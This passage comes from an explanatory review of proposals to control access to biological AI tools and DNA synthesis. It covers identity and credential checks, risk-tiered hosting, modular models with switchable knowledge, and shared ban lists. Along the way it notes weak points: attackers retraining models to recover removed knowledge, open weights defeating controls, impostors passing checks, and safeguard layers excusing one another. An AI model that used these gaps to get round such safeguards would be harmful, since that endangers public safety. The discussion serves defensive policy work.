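The user's stated purpose connects the tiers because reviewers judge outputs against it. If a researcher declared work on influenza vaccines, a reviewer will clear generated sequences that resemble viral proteins. The reviewer will question the same output more closely if it comes from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes, the small genomes inside the cell's energy-producing parts.

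In a draft from February 2026, Feldman and colleagues proposed shifting governance from inspecting content to verifying users. The version published in April presents verification as a supplement to content checks. The change makes sense, because institutions can't see what their researchers do with a tool, and a dishonest employee passes the identity check.

Feldman and colleagues expect little friction for honest users, since researchers already seek approval for grants and laboratory work and would apply only once. That is plausible for a university biologist, but a small firm would need an established institution to sponsor it or have to pay a third party to vouch for it. A host could also cut off a whole institution, including its honest scientists, if it repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble. This threat gives universities a reason to vet carefully, but also a reason to refuse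 to sponsor outsiders.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking the content of the answer first and the user's credentials second. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories, each requiring a particular proof. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When a classifier detects a restricted topic, the system checks whether the user has the required proof. If the user lacks it, the system refuses and names the proof needed, though it may instead answer and keep a fuller log when the classifier is unsure.

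Wybitul argues, correctly, that this can't hurt honest users if the developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, because they can decline and get the same refusal as before. The effect on safety depends on how many attackers fail the check, as the example with prepared impostors showed. Honest users do lose something if the developer also restricts questions that it now answers freely. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required proof for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests, and that a one-time ID check would cost under $2 per user. The certificates are a bigger obstacle, because some countries don't issue them.

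NTI's proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), sorts tools into four risk levels, with stronger proof required at each higher level.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
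| High | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

A user needs only a working email address and a link to a relevant institution to count as "identifiable" and "legitimate". To accept a user's reason, the host would add a video call or a government ID and look for signs of scientific work, such as publications. For a specific project, it would also look at grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers often require of someone who orders a sequence of concern.

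Carter and Butchello require less proof for hosted use than for a download because the host can monitor use on its own computers but not a copy on someone else's. They accept less verification in exchange for being able to detect misuse. They also warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make these judgments instead of an automated check.

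### What sellers have tried

None of the three proposals includes results from a trial of the whole design or gives error rates, but parts of them are in use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber applies Wybitul's principle to hacking, also without published error rates. For vouching, Feldman and colleagues point to the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. In that program, the government decides which pathogens need control and runs security checks on individuals, while registered laboratories manage day-to-day access.

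Carter and Butchello studied managed access to biological data and tools at six organisations, three with working controls and three still planning them. One with working controls, a small foundation, mainly wanted to protect its contributors' unpublished data and had mostly admitted people it already knew. Another, a US national laboratory, runs its epidemic model itself and briefs federal agencies on the results, so no outsider uses the model. Neither had to judge large numbers of strangers, the situation in which impostors would test the checks.

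Wybitul also suggested storing sensitive knowledge in separate parts of a model, so that a developer could switch them on for approved users. The idea was theoretical in 2025, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model that had never been trained on it, and it kept nearly all its general ability. The result held for models of up to 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

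Removing knowledge from a model could replace some of the classifier's work, since the model can't output information it doesn't have. Serving five different combinations of abilities took one training run instead of five. However, Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining only with small amounts of data, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the removed knowledge. The modules also don't help a developer decide whom to approve.

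### Models that nobody controls

Neither kind of check works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Feldman and colleagues accept that this defeats their design and want powerful biological tools to stay on their hosts' servers. They suggest that the government use research funding conditions or export controls to keep them there.

This would make scientists' work harder, because openness lets them check and build on each other's work. Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals, and many funders, require authors to share their data and tools openly. They argue that a hosted tool can reach more people than a published one, since many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a published tool themselves. Hosting is enough for people who only want to use the tool, but those who want to examine or rebuild it still need the full model. Carter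 and Butchello therefore ask hosts to treat peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access.

A developer might instead publish a model after removing dangerous material from its training data. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, warns in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this is not a robust safeguard for biological models, because AI agents that are good at programming can help retrain a model and recover some of what the developer left out. GovAI therefore expects verified access to matter more for powerful biological tools, though the argument applies only to tools that their developers haven't already released.

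The best reply in biology is that an attacker with an open model still has to obtain the DNA. It doesn't work for hacking, where an attacker needs only a computer. Even in biology, according to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls DNA screening only one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### Customers who go elsewhere

A company that asks awkward questions may lose customers to one that doesn't. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that safety shouldn't depend on every DNA company voluntarily giving up revenue, and calls for rules that bind them all. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, so a supplier couldn't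 escape it by moving abroad.

Peresson and Stadler make the same case for Europe and cite a cost-benefit study by the research institute RAND Europe. The study estimated that mandatory screening across the EU would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. Mandatory screening would avoid about €6 in losses for every €1 spent. Any such estimate depends on an assumed probability of a rare catastrophe, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than either total.

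For AI tools, Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts share a list of users and institutions that have lost access, so that a banned user can't move to a competitor. They would add names only on clear grounds, such as a confirmed lie on an application. With a shared list, though, one host's mistake could lock an honest researcher out everywhere. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, which seems inadequate for a list that all the hosts use.

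Slow checks also put a supplier at a competitive disadvantage, because they drive customers away. Monrad and colleagues have set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers. A supplier can pursue both aims by making its closer checks faster, as Acelas and colleagues tried to do with AI.

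### When one check excuses the other

Feldman and colleagues say that each tier makes up for the limits of the others. People may rely on this too early. A university may vet applicants lightly because it expects the host to notice misuse, while the host ignores a strange pattern because a respected university has vouched for the user.

The NTI framework carries a version of this risk because it requires less proof from hosted users on the assumption that the host will monitor them. Carter and Butchello describe many monitoring methods as underdeveloped. Until those methods work, a host that follows the table is relaxing verification and relying on a safeguard it may not have. Small academic developers are the most exposed, since they often lack the staff to maintain even a simple registration process.

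Feldman and colleagues reply by giving each side duties that it can't pass on. Institutions must vet people and their purposes, hosts must judge the institutions and monitor their own systems, and each can face consequences when it fails in its part. Clear duties make it easier to establish who was careless after an incident. To find a weak layer before an incident, a seller can test each layer with the other switched off, as Anthropic did when it measured Fable 5.1's refusals without its classifiers. Sellers could test verification with invented customers like those designed for testing DNA suppliers.
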